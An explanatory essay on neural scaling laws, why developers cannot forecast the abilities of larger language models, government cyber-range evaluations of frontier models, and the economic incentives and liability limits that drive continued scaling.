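# Why AI developers keep scaling up models whose abilities they cannot foresee, and whether regulation could slow them

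## What does a scaling law predict?

Before frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet, build a larger model, they can forecast a number that measures how well it will predict text. They have no comparable forecast of its abilities or of the harm people could do with it, and they must commit the money before they find out. Why they keep spending anyway, and whether regulation could slow them, depends first on what that number is and how far ahead anyone can forecast it.

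### The basic terms

Developers are scaling up large language models. Each one is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training data is mostly text, which software splits into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with the guidance of over 100 experts.

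Loss measures how badly the network predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers compute it by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to each actual next token, reversing the sign and averaging over the whole text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 means that the network gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 14 per cent.

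Pretraining produces a network that continues text. Developers then refine it, and reinforcement learning is an increasingly important part of that refinement. The network attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every answer uses some computing power.

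Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining they use a shortcut:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the factor of six by counting arithmetic operations. Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backward to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. This estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, but in a later check on models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters it came within about 10 per cent of a fuller count.

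### Where the idea comes from

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied what determines the loss. They trained networks of various shapes, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Shape had little effect. A network could be much wider and shallower than another of the same size and end up within a few per cent of its loss. The loss depended strongly on parameters, data and compute, falling along a power law in each as long as neither of the other two was in short supply.

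Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the result by a fixed factor. In this case, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 11 per cent. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Developers use "scaling" to mean using more training compute, usually with more parameters and data, to make a more capable model.

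A developer has to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into parameters, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the network 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the field took this approach. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used about the same amount of data for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters.

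This turned out to be a poor use of the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to how the training runs were scheduled. Training algorithms make large adjustments at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team had used the same timetable for every run, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. When the timetable matched the length of each run, the best policy was to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The team then tested this on one large model, Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly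 every task they tried, and scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0 on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it minimises only the loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers may deliberately train on far more tokens than this, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

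### The formula, with numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The first term is the unpredictability of text. Even an ideal predictor cannot know whether the next word will be "big" or "large", so no amount of compute brings the loss below E. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters. The third is the penalty for having trained on a finite amount of data.

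Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The shortcut puts its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The parameter penalty is 406.4 divided by (7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data penalty is about 0.163. Adding both to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Now suppose a developer has ten times the compute and divides it equally, multiplying both N and D by the square root of ten (about 3.16), to reach 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.86. The average probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 14.4 per cent to about 15.5 per cent.

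Only about 0.25 of the original 1.94 lay above the floor, and the tenfold increase in compute removed some 29 per cent of that. Another tenfold increase would remove about the same share of what is left. Because the remainder keeps shrinking, each tenfold increase produces a smaller absolute reduction than the one before. The formula does not show whether a fall of 0.07 matters to anyone who uses the model.

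The floor also explains why papers report exponents that seem to conflict. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published results and finds that nearly all studies get a compute exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a power law with no floor, as Kaplan's team did. Hoffmann's constants imply an exponent of about 0.154 once the floor is subtracted from the loss.

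Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* after trying to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they read the position and colour of each dot off a chart in the 2022 paper, which gave them 240 usable runs. The published constants fitted those runs badly and implied a best ratio of around 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The 2022 team confirmed that one cause was their fitting software, which had stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding the constants for print had made the error worse. The corrected formula has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which puts the best ratio back at about 20.

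Both sets of constants are applied below to the same four budgets, starting from Chinchilla's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss, 2022 constants | Predicted loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
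| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The correction did not change the advice to grow parameters and data together. That advice depends on α and β being nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows in a derivation that this keeps the best ratio almost constant as budgets grow. The forecast of the loss did change, though. With the corrected constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07, and the floor is 0.13 higher. Those are large differences for two fits to largely the same experiments, and the corrected fit is itself imprecise, with a standard error on B that is more than half of B.

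### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Developers cannot afford to train a frontier model several times and keep the best result, which Hoffmann and colleagues give as the reason for wanting a formula. Instead, a developer settles on a recipe (the network design, the mix of data and the training algorithm) and uses it to train a series of small models at different sizes and budgets. The developer then fits a curve like the one above to the final losses of those models. The curve indicates how to divide the large budget between parameters and tokens, and it gives an expected loss for the final training run, which produces the model for release. If the loss of that run ends up well above the expected figure, the engineers have reason to suspect a fault.

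The best-known public example is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L(C) = aC^b + c, a power law in compute with a floor c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* estimates that the smallest used about one ten-billionth. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI used this fit to accurately predict the model's final loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data.

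This is good evidence that loss can be forecast across a very wide gap, but it is one forecast, reported by the company that made it. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data mix, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast. The company also wrote in the same report that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

Extrapolation has done less well in other tests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests Hoffmann's formula on Hoffmann's own runs. The formula describes the runs well when it is fitted to all of them, but it does worse when it is fitted only to those that used less compute and then used to predict the larger ones. The error increases with the gap in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a sign of this themselves. When they drew separate trend lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs,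 the lines had different slopes. They left this curvature out of their formula and cautioned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none at intermediate scales.

Nobody can explain the curve, which makes it harder to know when to trust it. Hoffmann's team checked existing theory for the exponents to expect. Results for much simpler networks and for training algorithms in general suggested about one half for both, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. Three years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason this kind of loss follows a power law as unclear. A scaling law is therefore an empirical regularity, something like a growth chart for children. It summarises what has happened to models of a certain kind within a certain range, but includes no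 mechanism to show where that range ends.

A developer may leave the range in which the formula was fitted by, for example, changing the training recipe or running out of new text. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on how the text was cut into tokens and had no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann's runs used less than one full pass through the available data, so the formula was fitted on text that was nearly always new to the network. Bengio and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10 trillion tokens, which is less than the 14 trillion needed in the third row of the table above.

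Bengio and colleagues write that scaling laws have held so far across a millionfold range of model sizes, from small research models to systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But they call these laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and say that they may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. They also note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was consistent with the scaling laws, which suggests to them that more scaling may not bring a proportionate economic gain.

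### Curves for reinforcement learning and inference

Everything so far concerns pretraining, and developers now get a growing part of their improvement from later stages. Reinforcement learning has a scaling curve of its own, with a different shape. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems that a model solved as its reinforcement learning went on. A power law fitted the results less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

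R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the rate climbs. The success rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the ceiling.

It is much less clear how far ahead such a curve can be trusted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which some developers prefer because most training runs stop long before any ceiling shows. Both fit the observed range almost perfectly, although only the S-curve has a ceiling. Their forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the observed compute, and more erratic in coding and planning. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss spanned a factor of ten thousand in compute.

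Performance can also improve with inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer requests. A model that generates intermediate steps before it answers uses more compute per request and tends to do better on hard problems. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each question. The formula C ≈ 6ND does not include inference compute, so two users of the same trained model, with the same pretraining loss, can get quite different performance depending on how much compute they use per answer.

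## Why can developers not foresee what a larger model will be able to do?

To work out what people could do with a larger model, a developer that has forecast the model's loss must first use that forecast to predict the model's score on a particular test. It must then use the score to predict what people can do with the model outside the test, and the prediction becomes less reliable at each step.

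### From loss to test score

The loss is an average over tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any one ability. A model could get much better at balancing chemical equations and the loss would hardly change, because little text consists of chemical equations. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give this averaging as one reason why the loss poorly predicts scores on particular tasks. They also argue that no single kind of curve fits all tasks. Some scores rise steadily as models grow, some level off and some fall.

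Models trained on the same mix of data that reach the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). But the relationship between loss and score differs from task to task, and on some tasks the score does not always rise as the loss falls. A developer that changes its training data between generations also cannot assume that models with the same loss will have similar abilities.

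Even the choice of text for measuring the loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used a reading comprehension test to compare models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured the loss on C4's web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

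A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 30 per cent. If it spreads the other 70 per cent evenly, the right answer is still the most probable and the model gets the point. If it puts 40 per cent on one of the wrong answers, it gets nothing, even though the loss on the right answer is the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

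### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for one family of models was a poor guide to the other's.

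Experts have also misjudged why scaling up a model had not improved its scores. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training, and proposed a different kind of model. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

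Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. If a test gives no credit for partly right answers, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. When they plotted results with measures that change gradually, they found mostly smooth curves, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts.

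Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its probability of completing the whole task is then p^10. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, that probability rises from 11 per cent to 60 per cent.

| Success on each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all ten | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

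A plot of the top row shows steady progress, while a plot of the bottom row shows almost no progress until 70 per cent and then a steep climb. At 50 per cent, the model completes about one task in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. For six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They could not use this to predict the size at which the score would jump. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

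Some jumps remain even when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues replaced the usual score on two large multiple-choice exams with two gradual measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists a few other tasks on which performance jumps even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. Schaeffer's team had allowed that some real discontinuities could exist, and their argument probably explains many of the jumps, but not all.

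It also leaves a practical problem, because people often need the whole task done. A program with one broken part in ten may not run, and an intruder who gets through nine of ten steps has not reached the data. In such cases, the bottom row of the table is what matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer's team objected to calling the jumps unpredictable, not to all-or-nothing scores as such.

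In principle a developer could measure p in small models, extrapolate it to a larger one and calculate the success rate on the whole task, but the calculation magnifies any error in p. If the developer knows only that p will be between 0.88 and 0.92, the success rate could be anywhere from 28 to 43 per cent. The developer also has to know the task's steps in advance, and real steps are seldom independent or equally hard.

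### Attempts to forecast scores

OpenAI tried to forecast an ability of GPT-4 as well as its loss. Before training finished, it registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on smaller models' results. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which turns a steep curve like p^10 into a gentler one. The forecasts were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The success was narrow, and the problems OpenAI left out are probably where a new ability would have shown most clearly.

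In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying dimensions of ability could account for scores on many tests, and that families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into ability. Several supposedly sudden abilities followed an S-shaped curve that could be predicted from small models. The team could also precisely predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out many-step tasks by itself, from its results on simpler tests. This helps an evaluator who already has the model, but a developer that wanted to use the method before training would have to forecast the simpler scores too.

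Lourie and colleagues examined how often such forecasts can work at all. Researchers who predict scores from the loss commonly use a formula like this one:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is a measure of the loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. If the formula holds, plotting the score against exp(c·x) gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. The team re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) followed such a line. On the other 28, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped late, scattered widely or showed no trend.

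A good fit in one laboratory did not guarantee one in another. The team had results for ten of the tasks from a second project, which used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the format of the questions. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean line in one project and changed direction in the other. One test showed no trend in the second project, but only because that project's models were too similar in loss for one to be visible. The findings all come from reused data, and the second project's models had at most 1 billion parameters, so the 39 per cent figure is not a failure rate for frontier developers. The team thinks better methods may overcome some of the difficulty.

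Hu and colleagues, a group that includes all three members of Lourie's team, have since trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to extrapolate scores without assuming any particular curve. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves researchers had been fitting. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. An average error that small is useful for choosing between training recipes, but the error on one important task could still be large.

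Forecasts work best when little besides scale changes between the small models and the large one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. It also cites evidence that the later stages of training, on which frontier developers increasingly rely, can draw out abilities the model already had, so models with similar compute can perform very differently.

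### From test scores to real attacks

Even a perfect forecast of test scores would not show what a model can do in real use. Test questions often come from the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that people without access to the training data cannot tell whether the model has learned a method or remembered an answer. Most tests are also much shorter and tidier than real work.

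This second step has an unusually detailed public record in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, measures how well they can break into computer systems on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a collection of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI defines the length of each task as the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

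AISI fitted an exponential curve to the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate implies nearly a threefold increase in a year and the second nearly sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above both curves.

The size of the jump above the earlier trend is very uncertain, because the test had too few long tasks to find the two models' limits and few timed humans to compare them with. Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. The earlier trend was more robust, since leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI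 does not present its curve as a forecast, and could not tell whether the two models marked a faster trend or a one-time jump.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps into one attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first results, from April 2026. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. This was a solid improvement in average steps, but it also meant that a model could now sometimes complete the attack, which none had done before.

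A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10. The new version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), so the number of steps alone does not measure difficulty. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. AISI drew no conclusion about attacks on well-defended systems, because neither simulation had active defenders and the models started with access to the network.

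By December 2026 AISI had a harder range, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although it had earlier posted the best result on the easier range, The Last Ones, in a comparison covered by The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

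AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was wrong, but by somewhat less than it seems, because a fault in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models therefore faced an easier network than AISI had meant to build. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. These two conditions limit what the result implies for real companies, but they do less to explain why the forecast failed.

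### What stays unknown until the model exists

All of these forecasts concern tests that already existed. Developers cannot extrapolate the score on a test nobody has thought of, so they find it hardest to foresee which abilities will appear. Wei and colleagues noted that models can perform many tasks their developers did not explicitly train them on, and that developers probably do not know everything their models can do. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

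Developers can often name an ability in advance and still overestimate or underestimate how strong it will be. AISI's cyber trends were too low, and the verdict on GPT-3 and word meanings was too pessimistic. Earlier models had done worse on one task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. However, OpenAI overestimated GPT-4 on the easiest programming problems, and expecting every score to improve along with the loss would have been too optimistic for many of the tasks Lourie's team examined. Surprising successes probably get more publicity than disappointments, so the published cases are a poor guide to which error is more common.

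Progress can also be uneven within one field. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty do not match what is difficult for models.

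People discover other abilities only after training, when they find a better way to use the model. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, so testing it on smaller models would have shown no benefit. Letting a model use more tokens can also reveal new abilities. When Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of cyber tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

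Such discoveries can come after release. Versions of the Astra models with safeguards were already public when AISI published its Zero Energy results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI described those results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and said the models can probably do more than it had shared.

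## Why train a larger model without knowing what it will do?

A company can invest in a model without knowing what abilities it will have, as long as it expects the model to earn more than it costs. In 2022 a group at Anthropic, including Kaplan and several of his co-authors from the 2020 scaling-law paper, explained how scaling laws had made such investments look less risky.

### The argument from predictable returns

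*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) suggests that scaling laws help to justify spending on large models inside large institutions because they make the investment more predictable, which the paper calls "de-risking". A developer can calculate how much compute a planned run needs and roughly what it will cost, then use a scaling law to predict the loss. If the developer knows of a valuable output that improves smoothly as the loss falls, it can also estimate the return. The run then starts to look like an engineering project with a known cost and a fairly predictable payoff, rather than speculative research, which can absorb an open-ended sum for an uncertain result.

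The argument allows for much that developers cannot predict. Ganguli and colleagues accept that particular abilities can appear abruptly, and that nobody can predict which search queries a model will improve or which applications will fail. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. A company that sells one model for thousands of purposes earns roughly the average return across them, so it can tolerate some failures.

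"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" tests whether larger models do better at a valuable task, predicting how people would rate films. With almost no training for the task, the models made smaller errors as their size increased, and the improvement was smooth. The paper also lists public announcements of models about as large as GPT-3 or larger. Many came about a year after GPT-3, from companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea. The paper takes this as a sign that companies have strong economic incentives to build such models and also want the prestige, since a large model advertises its maker and helps it recruit researchers.

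Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others. Developers can estimate the cost of the final training run well, but they also spend heavily on earlier experiments, and they cannot calculate how many they will need to find a good training recipe. OpenAI reports that its forecast of GPT-4's loss was accurate.

The link from loss to a valuable output is the weakest. The film experiment measured errors on an existing set of ratings, not what a customer would pay. Lourie's team found that even test scores often fail to follow the loss in any simple way. Averaging over many uses helps if the disappointments are independent, but often they are not. Most of the revenue may come from one use, or a rival may release something better and take customers in every use.

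The authors worked for a company that trains large models, so their paper is good evidence of how developers reason about these investments, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is right.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the choice of where to spend compute

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If he was right, GPT-4.5's weakness at this commercially important task helps to explain why OpenAI later discontinued it, even though it had improved in line with the scaling laws.

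GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing the trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch judged that OpenAI had instead pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

One reason was a shortage of chips. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 of them at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000, probably more. Transformer concluded that OpenAI would have had to tie up about half its chips for three months, when it also needed chips to answer customers' requests and run experiments. No company could have kept up the old pace for long, either. Making models a hundred times larger every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity each year. You thought that was unrealistic, but that a hundredfold increase every three years, which requires nearly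 five times as much capacity each year, might be feasible.

The other reason was that developers had found ways to improve a model with less additional compute, above all reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for reinforcement learning, and a tenfold increase in either would improve the model equally. The increase would take 900 extra units in pretraining but only 9 in reinforcement learning, so a sensible developer would scale up reinforcement learning first. The advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning uses more compute. Once both stages use 100 units, another tenfold increase takes 900 extra units in either. By late 2025 the amounts of compute needed were already converging, and Epoch's researchers thought that compute for the later stages of training could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year.

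Developers can also spend money on inference. They pay for pretraining before the model earns any revenue, but they pay for most inference as customers use the model, and can charge customers for it. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so a small model that runs longer on hard questions may be more profitable than a larger one, even if the larger one would have a lower pretraining loss.

OpenAI could have waited another year and trained a much bigger model. Transformer attributes OpenAI's decision not to wait partly to intense pressure to release a better model soon, and with the chips available in 2025, reasoning was the quicker way to improve a model. A big pretraining run might not have succeeded anyway. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed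 a lack of the algorithmic improvements that other developers had found through experiments.

Epoch's researchers still expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and one of them, You, did not expect a 10^27 FLOP pretraining run until 2027. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but we cannot tell from its results on AISI's tests how much of the improvement came from pretraining. Total spending on compute has kept rising. Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. So far, when one kind of scaling has given disappointing results, developers have moved their compute to another.

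### Why uncertainty can attract investment

Ganguli's group explained why the outcome of a training run may be less uncertain than it looks. Developers may also find the remaining uncertainty attractive, because they can see how a model turned out before deciding what to do with it.

Economists call this kind of flexibility a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to take a later business step such as releasing a product. The option is worth more when the possible outcomes vary more, even if their average stays the same. Suppose two models cost the same to train. Releasing the first would certainly earn $1 billion, while releasing the second would be equally likely to earn $3 billion or lose $1 billion. The average is $1 billion in both cases. But if the developer can tell before release which outcome to expect, it will shelve a bad model and lose nothing more, so the second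 project is worth $1.5 billion on average. If the second model's outcomes were instead a gain of $5 billion or a loss of $3 billion, the average would still be $1 billion, but the project would be worth $2.5 billion.

The option protects the developer only from failures it notices in time. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the prospectus's warning that emergent capabilities may be discovered only after a model is in use, which could force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the parameters for anyone to download.

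Real options can also be a reason to wait. A company can't recover the money it spends on a training run, so if it expects to learn something useful next year, it may do better to wait until then. This reason is weaker than usual for frontier models, because the developer can learn much of what it wants to know only once somebody trains the model, and a rival may win the customers in the meantime.

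Developers also have less reason to be careful if they would not have to pay for all the harm their models could cause. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to cover its remaining debts. A company with $10 billion can lose no more than that, so it has no financial reason to take more care to avoid causing $100 billion of damage than to avoid causing $10 billion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell, shows that such companies tend to take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that other people would otherwise bear.

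Anthropic's prospectus warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic has large reserves of its own, which thezvi puts at about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but suppliers and lenders also have claims on that money. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, and in that case the size of the reserves would not matter.

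### Private and social returns

An invented example shows how far the developer's calculation can differ from society's. A training run costs $1 billion. The model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and returning $3 billion, a 49 per cent chance of disappointing and returning $0.5 billion, and a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of harm, of which the developer can pay only $10 billion.

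| Outcome | Probability | Counted by the developer | Counting the full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | +$3bn | +$3bn |
| Disappointment | 49% | +$0.5bn | +$0.5bn |
| Serious harm | 1% | −$10bn | −$100bn |
| Average return | | +$1.645bn | +$0.745bn |
| Average after the $1bn cost | | **+$0.645bn** | **−$0.255bn** |

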